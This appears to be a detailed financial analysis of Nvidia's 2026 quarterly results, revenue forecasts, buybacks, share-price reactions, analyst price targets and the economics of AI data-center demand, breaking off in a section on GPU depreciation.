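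The Motley Fool warns that companies with a lot of cash and few ways to grow often overpay for their own shares. Nvidia had many ways to grow, but its cash peaked when AI stocks were popular and its shares were hard to buy cheaply.

By a rough comparison with Nvidia's interest income, buying back shares at the May 21 price of $219.51 would have lowered earnings per share slightly if profit had stayed the same. First-quarter adjusted earnings were about $7.50 per share at an annual rate, while $219.51 kept in Nvidia's cash and bonds would have earned almost $8 a year after tax. The buyback could therefore raise earnings per share only if profit grew. By the third quarter, adjusted earnings had risen to an annual rate of $10.72 per share, well above the interest.

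The first quarter's purchases also look good at later prices. Nvidia paid about $185 a share before tax, and the price was 19% higher on May 21. That gain doesn't prove the shares were a bargain, since investors could have been too optimistic both times.

By September the shares traded at about 16.5 times the earnings that analysts expected over the next 12 months, the lowest multiple since January 2015 and well below the 15-year average of 30, BNN Bloomberg reported. Vivek Arya of Bank of America told McCarthy and Huang that buybacks often suggest a company considers its shares undervalued. But the multiple depends on earnings forecasts, and some analysts took the low figure as a sign that investors expected profit growth to slow. If AI spending fell sharply and earnings came in at half the forecast, Nvidia would have paid 33 times earnings for shares it bought at that multiple.

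### Purchases after May

Nvidia bought back $19.7 billion of its shares in the second quarter and about $22 billion in the third. In September its board approved another $150 billion for buybacks, the largest increase in a buyback program on record. The company said it expected to use all of the $235 billion then available by the end of January 2028.

Nvidia repurchased about $41 billion of its stock between the end of April and late October. That used the $38.5 billion left from before May and less than $3 billion of the $80 billion announced with the first-quarter results, so shareholders would have received nearly the same buybacks over those six months without the May approval.

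Under the September plan, Nvidia had $227.3 billion left at the end of October and five quarters to spend it. That works out to about $45 billion a quarter, twice what it had been buying. With the dividend, the total would be more than $51 billion a quarter. For this to be half of free cash flow, Nvidia would have to generate about $103 billion a quarter, compared with $43.8 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2027.

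## How did the $91 billion forecast compare with expectations, and how did investors react?

Nvidia's revenue forecast for the second quarter was about $4 billion above the average analyst estimate, but its shares closed 1.8% lower on May 21, the day after the report. They were down almost 5% after a week in which the main US stock indexes reached records. In August Nvidia reported second-quarter revenue of $96.2 billion, 5.7% more than it had predicted.

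### The forecast in full

Nvidia expected revenue of $91.0 billion, plus or minus 2% ($89.2 billion to $92.8 billion), excluding data center compute sales to China. It predicted an adjusted gross margin of 75.0%, plus or minus half a percentage point, and adjusted operating expenses of about $8.3 billion, 11% more than in the first quarter. The corresponding GAAP forecasts were 74.9% and $8.5 billion.

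Together these numbers imply adjusted operating income of about $60 billion, up from $53.8 billion. If interest income stayed the same and Nvidia paid tax at 17%, the middle of its forecast range, it would earn about $2.06 a share.

On Nvidia's call, Kress said full-year operating expenses would grow by a percentage in the upper 40s because the company was doing more research and using AI tools more heavily. She also lowered the expected tax rate by one percentage point, to between 16% and 18%, citing a change in where the company earned its profit.

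The forecast implied revenue growth of 11.5% from the first quarter, well below the 20% quarterly growth Nvidia had just reported. Year-over-year growth would rise from 85% to 95%. But excluding H20 sales from the year-earlier quarter, first-quarter growth was 107%, so the forecast pointed to slower growth in the rest of the business.

### What analysts and investors had expected

Analysts on average expected second-quarter revenue of $86.84 billion according to LSEG (RTÉ, *Nvidia bets on new data centre chips for growth*) and $87.29 billion according to FactSet (ClickOrlando, *Nvidia Q1 results surpass Wall Street expectations*, 2026). The $91 billion midpoint of Nvidia's forecast was 4% to 5% higher. This was a smaller surprise than in February, when Nvidia's forecast beat the average estimate by 7%.

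Some analysts had hoped for much more than $91 billion, and King reported estimates as high as $96 billion. Joaquim (2026) pointed out in *US Stocks Pull Back* that Nvidia's earlier forecasts had commonly reached the upper end of analysts' estimates, but this one didn't.

Analysts' estimates aren't directly comparable with Nvidia's own forecasts, because the estimates are meant to predict the revenue Nvidia will report, and Nvidia usually reports more than it forecasts. In May 2025 Nvidia forecast $45.0 billion for the following quarter and then took in $46.7 billion, 3.9% more. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027 it beat its forecast by 4.6%. An investor who expected the same again would have read $91 billion as about $95 billion, and the highest estimate would have looked only slightly optimistic.

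Published estimates made little allowance for this habit. According to Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia doubles quarterly revenue to $96 billion*, the average estimate had risen to $92.2 billion by August. That was just 1.3% above the midpoint of Nvidia's forecast. The consensus was therefore easy to beat, and nobody publishes a reliable figure for what investors privately expected.

### The share price before and after

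| | Nvidia share price | Compared with May 20 | Approximate market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | $196.50 | −12.1% | $4.76 trillion |
| May 14 | $235.74 | +5.5% | $5.71 trillion |
| May 20, before the report | $223.47 | | $5.41 trillion |
| May 21 | $219.51 | −1.8% | $5.32 trillion |
| May 22 | $215.33 | −3.6% | $5.22 trillion |
| May 27, near the close | $212.58 | −4.9% | $5.15 trillion |

The prices come from StatMuse (2026), and the market values assume the 24.2 billion shares outstanding at the end of April.

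Nvidia's shares moved in both directions on the evening of the report. An early Reuters story had them up 1.3% in after-hours trading. ClickOrlando later gave a price of $222.12, down 0.6%, and the version of the Reuters story on RTÉ's site had them down 1.6%. The next day, they rose as high as $227.40, a gain of 1.8%, but closed down about 1.8%.

That loss took about $96 billion off Nvidia's market value, but the percentage drop was ordinary. The shares had risen or fallen by more on nine of the previous 22 trading days.

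The broader market rose on May 21, so it can't explain the fall in Nvidia's shares. The S&P 500 gained 0.2%, the Nasdaq composite 0.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 0.6%, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 5/21/2026* (2026). All three had dropped earlier in the day and recovered when oil prices fell, and the Dow closed at a record. By May 27 all three were at records, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 5/27/2026* (2026), and the S&P 500 had gained 1.2% since Nvidia's report.

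Other chip stocks were mixed. In overnight trading after the report, Intel and AMD slipped 0.7% while Arm gained nearly 3%, according to Stocktwits' *NVDA Stock Extends Fall Overnight Despite Handy Q1 Beat*. Nvidia had just predicted strong CPU sales, and its new Vera CPU uses cores based on Arm's technology. In South Korea, the memory maker SK Hynix, an Nvidia supplier, rose 11.2% and Samsung Electronics rose 8.5%. Jamaica Gleaner's *US stocks drift after oil prices rise* (2026) attributes Samsung's gain to a labor agreement that averted a strike, so that gain is weak evidence of how investors viewed Nvidia's results.

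### The swing that options traders had expected

Before a company reports its results, option prices give a rough idea of how far traders think its shares might move. A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price, and a put option is the right to sell one. Suppose a share costs $220 and a trader pays a total of $12 for a call and a put, both with a set price of $220. The trader makes money only if the share moves by more than $12 in either direction before the options expire. If many people will pay $12, they must think a swing of about that size is plausible.

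Nvidia's options implied a share price move of about 6.5% on May 21, or roughly $355 billion of market value, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia shares set for US$350 billion price swing after earnings, options show* (2026). That was more than the 5.6% implied before the February results but less than the 7.6% average move after past reports. The shares actually moved 1.8% that day, and their fall over the following week was also smaller than 6.5%.

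Saxo's *Options Brief* (2026) calculated a lower implied move of 5.2% from options expiring on May 22, which gave a range of $209.08 to $232.14. Nvidia closed that day at $215.33, within the range. Banks and data firms calculate implied moves differently, so a gap of one percentage point between two estimates isn't surprising.

Many options traders were also betting on a rise. Chris Murphy of Susquehanna, an options trading firm, told Reuters that such bets on technology stocks had gone from a five-year low in March to a five-year high by mid-May. One trader had bought 25,000 contracts for a position that would pay off if Nvidia climbed to $260 within about two weeks. At $1.78 a share and the usual 100 shares per contract, the position cost about $4.5 million. A week after the report, Nvidia would have needed to rise another 22% to reach $260.

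### Why the shares could fall after good results

Investors had expected a strong report, and Nvidia's share price already reflected that. The shares rose 20% in the seven trading days to May 14, which added about $950 billion to the company's market value. They fell 5% before May 20 but were still well above their level at the start of the month. Kyle Rodda, an analyst at the broker Capital.com, called the results "a garden variety beat" in Kiplinger's *Stocks Are Choppy After Nvidia Earnings*. He said the large cloud companies' strong results had signaled it weeks earlier.

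A single quarter's profit above expectations also adds very little to the value of a company this large. Nvidia's forecast was about $4.2 billion above the LSEG average. At a 75% gross margin and a 17% tax rate, the difference would add about $2.6 billion in profit, or 11 cents a share. If investors had raised their estimates for that quarter alone, the shares should have gained about 0.05%. A much larger move in either direction must come mainly from changed expectations for later years, or from trading that has little to do with the results.

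Jacob Bourne of Emarketer told Reuters that another beat was "essentially priced in". He said investors wanted to know whether AI construction would continue into 2027 and 2028, and whether rival chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel would take some of the inference work. Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha, which compiles analysts' estimates, said revenue growth was likely to slow to about 36% in the next fiscal year. She thought the years of massive increases in forecasts might be over, according to Wealth Professional's *Nvidia revenue jumps but shares slide for third time after earnings*. In the same article, Daniel Newman of the Futurum Group compared Nvidia to Apple as a safe investment and said investors seeking outsized returns were looking at other AI companies.

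The reaction to the next report supports this explanation. In August Nvidia forecast $108.0 billion for the third quarter, 3.9% above the $103.9 billion average that Gerut cites. By that measure the surprise was slightly smaller than in May. The shares dipped at first, then rose more than 5% in after-hours trading while executives spoke on the call. This time Nvidia also gave a forecast for fiscal 2028, which it hadn't done in May, and the 70% growth it predicted was far above the 44% that analysts expected. The next day Nvidia lifted the US market more than any other stock, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 8/27/2026* (2026). The longer forecast may not fully explain the gains, because the second quarter's results had also beaten estimates.

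Some analysts attributed the fall in Nvidia's shares in May to profit-taking. The stock had gained nearly 70% over the previous year, against 27% for the S&P 500, so many shareholders had large gains to protect. But Nvidia was up only 19% since the start of 2026, while the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the main index of US-listed chip stocks, was up 57%, so investors who wanted to lock in that year's gains generally had larger ones in other chip stocks. Jamaica Gleaner also mentions complaints that AI stocks were too expensive and that Nvidia was investing in companies that use its chips. Both complaints were already months old, so neither explains why the shares fell that day.

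Nvidia's shares fell while the market rose, and traders had been prepared for a much bigger move, but prices can't show which of these explanations is right. If the shares had closed at the day's high instead of near its low, commentators could have credited the same report with a 1.8% rise.

In May, Nvidia's shares fell on the first trading day after quarterly results for the fourth time in a row, the first such run since 2002, according to MarketWatch figures cited by Osipov in *Nvidia fell after the report for the fourth straight time*. The run isn't strong evidence of a pattern, because if rises and falls were equally likely, any four reactions in a row would all be falls one time in 16. Kawa writes in *What Wall Street’s saying about Nvidia’s Q1 results* that the first day's move had been a poor guide to how the shares did afterward.

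### What analysts told their clients

Most analysts who follow Nvidia became more optimistic after the report. A price target is the price an analyst expects a share to reach, usually in about a year. Most of the price target changes below come from Osipov. Needham's comes from Kawa, and JPMorgan's comes from Miami Herald's *JPMorgan resets Nvidia stock price target after earnings*.

| Firm and analyst | Old target | New target | New target compared with $219.51 |
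|---|---|---|---|
| Baird | $300 | $500 | +128% |
| Evercore ISI | $352 | $413 | +88% |
| Bank of America (Vivek Arya) | $320 | $350 | +59% |
| Wedbush (Dan Ives) | $300 | $330 | +50% |
| Bernstein (Stacy Rasgon) | $300 | $315 | +44% |
| Morgan Stanley (Joseph Moore) | $285 | $288 | +31% |
| Goldman Sachs (James Schneider) | $250 | $285 | +30% |
| JPMorgan (Harlan Sur) | $265 | $280 | +28% |
| Needham (Quinn Bolton) | $240 | $270 | +23% |
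| Seaport (Jay Goldberg) | $140 | $180 | −18% |

Stocktwits counted 59 Buy ratings among 62 analysts, with two Holds and one Sell, and an average price target of $292.35, a third above the share price. When 95% of analysts recommend a stock, the recommendation provides little information. The analysts' reasons and the range of their targets, from $180 to $500, are more useful.

Arya told clients to "ignore this noise" about the share price. Like Huang, he expected ACIE to outgrow Hyperscale, and he thought Nvidia had a near-monopoly in ACIE. Bolton made much the same case. Rasgon was more interested in CPUs. Nvidia predicted about $20 billion of CPU revenue that year, and he thought the company could match or outgrow the traditional CPU makers. He also welcomed the larger shareholder payouts. Schneider expected payouts to help too, along with higher spending forecasts from the hyperscalers.

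Many analysts argued that the shares were cheap. On May 22 they traded at just over 22 times the earnings analysts expected for the next 12 months, compared with nearly 47 times for AMD and about 95 times for Intel, according to Invezz's *Nvidia stock continues to struggle after earnings, but analysts remain firmly bullish* (2026). Intel's multiple is a poor comparison because temporarily low earnings can make a multiple very high. Microsoft, at 22.7, and Meta, at 18.5, had multiples similar to Nvidia's. Morningstar raised its estimate of the shares' value from $260 to $280, saying that growth was still modestly ahead of its expectations.

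Stocktwits reported that Jefferies found Nvidia "remarkably cheap" but wasn't sure that investors would come back, because they were worried about competing AI chips and customers spreading their orders across more suppliers. Jefferies still raised its price target from $275 to $300.

Arya's $350 target valued Nvidia at 26 times his estimate of its 2027 earnings, with its cash counted separately, according to the Miami Herald. Ignoring the cash, that implies earnings of about $13.50 a share. At 22 times those earnings, the shares would be worth about $296. So roughly $54 of the $130 increase he predicted depended on investors paying a higher multiple of earnings, and the rest depended on profit growing as he expected.

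Goldberg, who had the only target in the table below the market price, agreed that Nvidia was doing well but expected it to miss sales for lack of supply, giving AMD and Google an opening. He thought AMD had obtained extra production at TSMC, using capacity that smartphone makers didn't need that year, while Nvidia had failed to do the same. Moore took nearly the opposite view, at least for CPUs, and expected Nvidia's purchasing to put it in a very strong position during the shortage.

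Nvidia obtained enough parts to exceed its revenue forecasts in each of the next two quarters, which fits Moore's view. But it still couldn't meet all the demand in November, as Goldberg had predicted. Otto's figure of 36% for the next fiscal year looks much too low beside Nvidia's own forecast, which it raised to about 75% in November, according to AlphaSense. That fiscal year hasn't started, so neither figure can be checked against actual results yet.

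### The forecast against the results

| | Q1 FY27 result | Q2 FY27 forecast | Q2 FY27 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $81.6 billion | $91.0 billion | $96.2 billion |
| Gross margin, adjusted | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Operating expenses, adjusted | $7.4 billion | $8.3 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Operating income, adjusted | $53.8 billion | About $60 billion (implied) | $64.0 billion |
| Earnings per share, adjusted | $1.87 | About $2.06 (implied) | $2.22 |

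Nvidia's second-quarter revenue was $5.2 billion above the midpoint of the forecast and $3.4 billion above the top of the range. As in the first quarter, Nvidia predicted its margin and expenses almost exactly but underestimated its sales. Revenue grew 106% from a year earlier, so the slowdown that the forecast had implied after excluding H20 sales barely happened.

Analysts' average estimates in May were more than 10% too low, further off than Nvidia's own forecast, though the highest estimate, $96 billion, was almost exactly right. The investors who found $91 billion disappointing therefore judged the quarter better than the average analyst, but that doesn't mean they were right to sell.

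| Quarter | Nvidia's forecast | Top of the range | Revenue | Revenue above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 FY26 | $45.0 billion | $45.9 billion | $46.7 billion | 3.9% |
| Q1 FY27 | $78.0 billion | $79.6 billion | $81.6 billion | 4.6% |
| Q2 FY27 | $91.0 billion | $92.8 billion | $96.2 billion | 5.7% |
| Q3 FY27 | $108.0 billion | $110.2 billion | $115.8 billion | 7.2% |

Revenue finished above the top of the range in all four quarters. Even without the chip sales to China that the forecast had left out, third-quarter revenue would have been 5.0% above the midpoint. A range that covered the likely outcomes would sometimes have been too high, so "plus or minus 2%" is a poor description of Nvidia's uncertainty.

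Nvidia may forecast only what it is confident its suppliers can deliver, in which case any extra parts would push revenue above the range. It also has reason to be cautious, because missing a forecast would probably hurt the shares more than beating one would help them. In November it forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $130 billion and widened the range to 3% on either side, which puts the top at $133.9 billion. If it beats the midpoint by as much as it did in any of these four quarters, revenue will be between $135 billion and $139 billion, above the range again.

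## Could the demand for Nvidia's chips last

Demand will probably last for another year or so. By November 2026 Nvidia was forecasting 75% revenue growth for fiscal 2028 and still couldn't make enough to fill its customers' orders. After that, demand depends on whether those customers earn enough from AI to pay for the equipment, and on how much of it they buy from Nvidia rather than design themselves.

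### The $1 trillion forecast

In May, Kress told analysts that Nvidia had "full confidence" in $1 trillion of revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin products from 2025 through the end of calendar 2027. Six months earlier, on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), she had forecast half as much, $500 billion, through the end of calendar 2026.

The $1 trillion isn't a sum of signed contracts. On the earlier call, Kress described the half trillion as "visibility", which can include plans that customers haven't yet turned into orders.

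The $1 trillion total also leaves out some products. Huang told James Schneider of Goldman Sachs that it didn't include Vera CPUs sold on their own or LPX, a specialized product for very fast responses. But he expected the largest addition to come from winning more of the computing that leading AI developers use.

Nvidia doesn't report revenue by chip generation. The closest measure is data center revenue, which is an upper limit because it also includes older Hopper chips and separately sold CPUs. The fiscal 2026 total below relies partly on growth rates that Nvidia gave in August (Nvidia, 2026) and November.

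| Period | Data center revenue | Total since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $194 billion | $194 billion |
| Q1 FY27 | $75 billion | $269 billion |
| Q2 FY27 | $89 billion | $358 billion |
| Q3 FY27 | $108 billion | $465 billion |
| Q4 FY27, implied by Nvidia's forecast | About $121 billion | About $586 billion |
| Fiscal 2028, implied by 75% growth | About $690 billion | About $1.28 trillion |

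The last two rows assume that data centers keep bringing in 93% of revenue, as they did in the third quarter.

When Kress repeated the forecast in May, Nvidia had booked at most 27% of the $1 trillion, with seven of the twelve quarters left. Data center revenue had to grow about 8% a quarter to reach the full amount. It had grown 21% in the latest quarter, so the forecast was cautious compared with recent growth.

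By August, even skeptical estimates pointed to more than $1 trillion. According to Gerut, analysts expected revenue of roughly $570 billion in fiscal 2028, which would have brought the three-year total to about $1.1 trillion. On Nvidia's August call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein calculated that the company's forecast at the time, 70% growth, implied about $200 billion more than the earlier outlook. Without separately sold CPUs, the table's $1.28 trillion falls to roughly $1.2 trillion, close to Rasgon's figure.

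### Did hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2026?

Capital spending is what a company pays for things it will use for years, such as buildings and servers. In her prepared remarks in May, Kress said analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027. Later on the same call, Huang told Ben Reitzes that "they're at $1 trillion this year."

Kress had the right year. In August she said the five largest hyperscalers would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Huang may have been counting more companies, since he spoke of "five or six, seven" of them, but the extra one or two would have had to spend $200 billion between them to bring the 2026 total to $1 trillion. His number also doesn't fit the forecasts Reitzes mentioned, which were for growth of 90% to 100% in 2026. If spending doubled to $800 billion, it was about $400 billion in 2025, and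 reaching $1 trillion would have taken growth of 150%.

The difference affects how much room there seems to be for growth. Spending would have to rise only 30% to reach $1.3 trillion if it were already at $1 trillion in 2026, but it has to rise more than 60% from $800 billion. Nvidia's forecast for the following year depends heavily on that increase.

### The $3 trillion to $4 trillion forecast

Kress also said that AI infrastructure spending was on track to reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year by the end of the decade. Nvidia executives had already given the same range the previous November, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

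It isn't clear whose spending the range covers. Kress applied it to AI infrastructure as a whole, while Huang said the hyperscalers' own spending was growing toward it. If Huang is right, the five largest hyperscalers would have to raise their spending by 32% to 45% a year between 2027 and 2030. The range is easier to reach if Kress is right, because spending by AI clouds, governments and other companies also counts.

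Either way, the amount of construction would be enormous. Huang said in August that a gigawatt of data center capacity cost about $60 billion, of which Nvidia could supply about $40 billion. At $60 billion per gigawatt, $3 trillion to $4 trillion would pay for 50 to 67 gigawatts of new capacity every year. By comparison, Kress expected the AI clouds that use Nvidia's chips to grow from about 3 gigawatts to 8 during 2026, and she said OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia's systems totaled about 12 gigawatts.

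Nvidia could bring in the same revenue from fewer gigawatts of data centers if it earned more from each one. Its potential revenue per gigawatt had risen from about $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, and Huang expected it to keep rising. This lets Nvidia grow even where electricity is scarce, but only if customers can also earn more from each gigawatt.

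### How Google's and Amazon's chips differ

Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon designs Trainium chips, both mainly for the multiplications in neural networks. A TPU is built around a large grid of multipliers that pass their results directly to their neighbors, so the chip reads and writes memory less often. An Nvidia GPU also has units for this kind of multiplication, but it surrounds them with thousands of general-purpose cores, so it can run a wider variety of programs, including new kinds of models that its designers didn't anticipate. The specialized chips devote less of their area and electricity to flexibility that their owners may not need.

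Nvidia also sells to almost anyone, and every large cloud offers its GPUs. Google and Amazon developed their chips for their own data centers and rent them out mostly through their own clouds, so a developer who writes software for Amazon's Trainium can't easily move it to Microsoft's cloud. AMD competes with Nvidia more directly because it also sells general-purpose GPUs to outside customers.

A cloud company that designs its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, but how much it saves depends on how well its chips perform. In Huang's example of a one-gigawatt site, Nvidia equipment costs $40 billion and everything else costs $20 billion. If the cloud company could fill the site with its own equipment for $20 billion, the total cost would fall from $60 billion to $40 billion. Each token would then be cheaper only if the site produced more than two thirds as many tokens as the Nvidia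 site. Below that level, the Nvidia site would be the better investment despite its higher price.

This example favors Nvidia more when electricity is scarce. A company that can get only one gigawatt may prefer the equipment that produces the most, even if each token costs a little more, because it can't build a second site. When power and buildings are easier to get, price matters more. Nvidia's rising prices also make custom chips more attractive, because the potential savings can pay for more chip design. Equipment at half the price would have saved $9 billion per gigawatt compared with Hopper, which cost $18 billion, and would save $20 billion compared with Vera Rubin, which costs $40 billion.

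Few companies buy enough chips to justify designing their own. Huang is probably right that most AI clouds, factories and governments won't do so, but many of them can also rent Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

The AI laboratories are a more immediate threat. Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out on the August call that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing chips, and that OpenAI had just claimed its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Blackwell. Huang replied that many such chips handle only inference for one cloud or service, while customers can use Nvidia's for every stage of AI work and in any cloud. He said he had "100% confidence" that the laboratories would remain customers. They may well keep buying from Nvidia while moving their most predictable inference to their own chips. Flexibility matters least for that work, because a company that serves one model to millions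 of people knows exactly what its chips have to do.

So far the hyperscalers have bought more from Nvidia while also developing alternatives. In August, Amazon's AWS agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Google planned to offer its cloud customers clusters of up to 960,000 Rubin GPUs. But during a shortage, a company may buy every chip it can get from every supplier, so these orders don't show which chips it would choose if supply were plentiful.

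### Was Nvidia gaining share?

Huang said in May that Nvidia was gaining share in inference "very, very quickly", but he gave no percentage and didn't define the market. He said this was because more companies were developing leading models and Anthropic had begun to use Nvidia's chips in large numbers.

More model developers give Nvidia more customers, but not necessarily a larger share of the market, since Google and Amazon may be growing just as fast. Anthropic's move to Nvidia is better evidence of a growing share, because it added a large buyer that had relied almost entirely on Amazon's and Google's chips. At Blackwell prices, a single gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic would bring Nvidia about $25 billion, a third of its data center revenue in the quarter.

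Even so, Anthropic was expanding so fast that it could have bought more chips from every supplier. Kress was more careful than Huang, saying Nvidia's share of leading models "will grow significantly", with much of the new capacity still to come.

Outsiders can't measure inference share directly, and even Epoch AI estimates chip numbers by manufacturer, not by use. Huang also said that Nvidia was gaining share among the hyperscalers. That claim is easier to test because the hyperscalers' capital spending should indicate how much they could have spent on chips.

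Nvidia's original May figures supported him. Hyperscale revenue had grown 115% from a year earlier, faster than the 90% to 100% growth that analysts expected in the hyperscalers' capital spending. But after Nvidia reclassified one customer in August, the growth rate fell to 93%. Over the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 combined, revised Hyperscale revenue grew about 86%, based on the later growth rates that Tom's Hardware reported. If all of the previous year's H20 sales to China were in this category, that growth was 97% without them.

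Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers therefore grew about as fast as the hyperscalers' total capital spending. The figures don't show Nvidia rapidly gaining share, but it could have gained or lost some ground against other chip designers, because capital spending also covers land, buildings and memory, whose share of the total can change.

### Vera Rubin

Vera Rubin combines the Vera CPU, the Rubin GPU and several networking chips. In May Nvidia described it as seven kinds of chips in five types of rack. Kress said it would process up to 35 times as much inference as Blackwell and earn the data center's owner up to 10 times as much revenue.

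Those two numbers imply a steep fall in prices. If a data center produces 35 times as many tokens but earns only 10 times as much, each token sells for 71% less. This is a rough estimate, because the "up to" figures may describe different cases. Even so, Nvidia's argument for the product assumes both much cheaper tokens and a very large increase in demand for them.

Vera Rubin's launch went well. Nvidia began production shipments in August, and by late October the platform had brought in nearly $20 billion, or about 18% of that quarter's data center revenue. Kress had predicted about 20%. Tom's Hardware reported that hyperscalers had the new systems working in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell. The racks were similar to those of the previous generation, which probably helped.

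Huang said every leading model developer would adopt Vera Rubin from the start, which hadn't been true of Blackwell. That may bring Nvidia new customers, but many early Vera Rubin buyers would otherwise have bought Blackwell, so the $20 billion wasn't all additional revenue.

### How big is the CPU business?

Nvidia expected nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue in fiscal 2027. Arya asked whether that included the Vera chips inside Vera Rubin racks, and Huang said it covered only standalone CPUs. But Kress had called it "total CPU revenue" earlier on the call. In August she again gave a total, but described it as "demand" for about $20 billion of server CPUs. Demand can exceed shipments, so Nvidia's CPU sales for the year could be lower.

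The distinction matters because a CPU that comes with a rack of GPUs isn't a new line of business. Nvidia's older Grace CPU brought in just over $5 billion over the 12 months to July. Reaching $20 billion with CPUs sold alongside GPUs would be much easier than reaching it with standalone sales, which would mean taking a lot of business from Intel and AMD.

In *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, Futurum Group analyst Nick Patience (2026) doubts that standalone CPU sales will arrive as quickly as Nvidia suggests. He points to established competition from AMD, Intel and the hyperscalers' own CPUs, and thinks Nvidia has yet to prove at scale that agents will need so many CPUs. Nvidia claims that Vera does up to twice as much work per watt as conventional server CPUs, but that may not persuade buyers to switch if they have years of software written for Intel's and AMD's processors.

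Nvidia's future wouldn't depend on CPUs alone, even if they sold very well. Kress expected CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, but even $45 billion would be only about 6% of the revenue Nvidia forecast for that year. CPU sales could also fall in the same downturn as GPU sales, because Nvidia expects to sell both to the same customers for the same AI agents.

### LPX and very fast answers

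LPX is a rack of chips that use technology from Groq, a company Nvidia partnered with in 2025. Reading from memory often limits how fast a model can answer, and most AI chips keep the model's numbers in separate memory chips. LPX uses SRAM, a type of memory built into the processor. SRAM is much faster but takes up a lot of space, so each chip can hold only a small part of a model.

Huang said LPX answers individual users very quickly but serves fewer of them, holds smaller models and handles long documents or large collections of code less well. He expected providers to add it to Vera Rubin for premium services that charge more per token. He said such services might someday make up 20% of the market, but in May they made up "a lot less".

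Kress said in August that LPX had produced nearly four times as many tokens per second as the next best system in a test by Artificial Analysis. The test didn't measure cost, which Huang said would be higher per token. LPX is useful mainly as a defense, because without it companies that wanted the fastest answers would have to go to a specialized competitor.

### Power and buildings

Expanding the energy supply for data centers takes years and faces regulatory, technical and construction problems, according to Nvidia's 10-Q.

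At $25 billion per gigawatt, the data center equipment Nvidia sold in the first quarter was enough for about 3 gigawatts. At Vera Rubin's $40 billion per gigawatt, the sales it forecast for fiscal 2028 would be enough for about 17 gigawatts, or more if Blackwell remained a large part of the mix. Customers could put some of the new equipment in existing buildings, but to make room they would have to retire older GPUs that were still in demand.

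Utilities can't add power capacity as quickly as chip factories can raise output, and making GPUs sooner doesn't help a data center whose substation is late. For now, chips and memory were also in short supply, so it was hard to tell how much the lack of power was holding Nvidia back.

### Can AI revenue pay for it?

In November 2025, Fortune reported doubts that AI services would earn enough to keep up with the spending. For a rough estimate of the revenue needed, suppose the $40 billion of Nvidia equipment in a one-gigawatt data center lasts five years, and the rest of the site, which costs $20 billion, lasts 20. The owner then has to recover $9 billion a year, plus about half a billion for electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour if the site runs constantly. That requires about $9.5 billion of revenue a year before paying interest and staff or making any profit.

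The $1.3 trillion that hyperscalers expected to spend in 2027 would pay for almost 22 of these gigawatts, which would have to bring in about $205 billion a year. After five years of building at that pace, the total capacity added would have to bring in about $1 trillion a year. The required amount is lower because some of the capital spending is for things other than AI. AI also improves search results and advertisements, so not all of the money has to come from AI subscriptions.

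Kress offered evidence that spending on AI was producing revenue. She said in August that the hyperscalers' revenue growth was speeding up and their margins were expanding as new GPUs came into use. Cloud companies had a backlog of more than $2 trillion in services that customers had agreed to buy but not yet received. She also counted nearly 20 AI start-ups with revenue above $1 billion a year, up from 13 at the end of 2025.

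The backlog is about as large as the top five hyperscalers' combined capital spending for 2026 and 2027. But cloud companies have to pay to run the services as well as build the data centers, and they may need several years to collect the money. They can collect it only from customers that stay in business, and Kress didn't say how much of the backlog came from AI laboratories that needed Nvidia's help with financing.

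Another of her figures makes demand look more fragile. She said venture capital funds had put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such funding went to computing. That would be about $280 billion, compared with the $164 billion of data center revenue Nvidia reported for its first two quarters. Companies don't spend the money immediately, and it also pays for electricity, buildings and other suppliers' chips. Even so, investors rather than AI users evidently still funded a large part of the demand for computing, and investors can stop quickly.

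Huang was far more optimistic. He told analysts in August he had heard that one of these data centers could now earn back its cost in less than a year, but he didn't name a company. To do that, a $60 billion site would have to earn $60 billion a year after operating costs, more than six times what it needs in the calculation above. Some customers may have come close by renting out scarce GPUs at high prices. Such returns are probably not typical, because they would attract enough new capacity to bring prices down.

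Cheaper tokens make it harder to tell whether demand will last. Kress said in August that Vera Rubin cut the cost of a token to a thirty-fifth of its cost on Blackwell Ultra. If prices fell by that much, customers would have to use 35 times as many tokens to spend the same amount. Huang estimated that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using AI directly, so a wide shift to agents could produce that increase once. If later generations of chips lowered prices further, usage would have to rise again.

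Open models could also lower prices, because anyone can download and run one, so companies that offer the same model have to compete on price. Nvidia warned in its 10-Q that it would lose sales if customers ran open models on competitors' chips. Huang said nearly all open models ran on Nvidia's chips. But in August, Timothy Arcuri of UBS raised the possibility that open models may take business from the large laboratories, which Nvidia was counting on for about a quarter of its business the following year. Huang thought both kinds of model would keep growing. If he is wrong, Nvidia could sell more chips to companies running open models and still lose some of its biggest customers' orders.

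### How long does a GPU stay useful?

In their accounts, companies spread the cost of a GPU over the years they expect to use it, which is called depreciation. Large cloud companies have commonly used five or six years for servers. Skeptics argue that AI chips lose their value sooner because Nvidia now releases a better generation every year, so cloud companies' reported profits are too high.

Suppose a cloud company buys $12 billion of GPUs and earns $5 billion a year from them after paying for electricity and staff.

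| | Depreciation over six years | Depreciation over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Yearly profit | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Profit over the first three years | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| Value left in the accounts after three years | $6 billion | Nothing |

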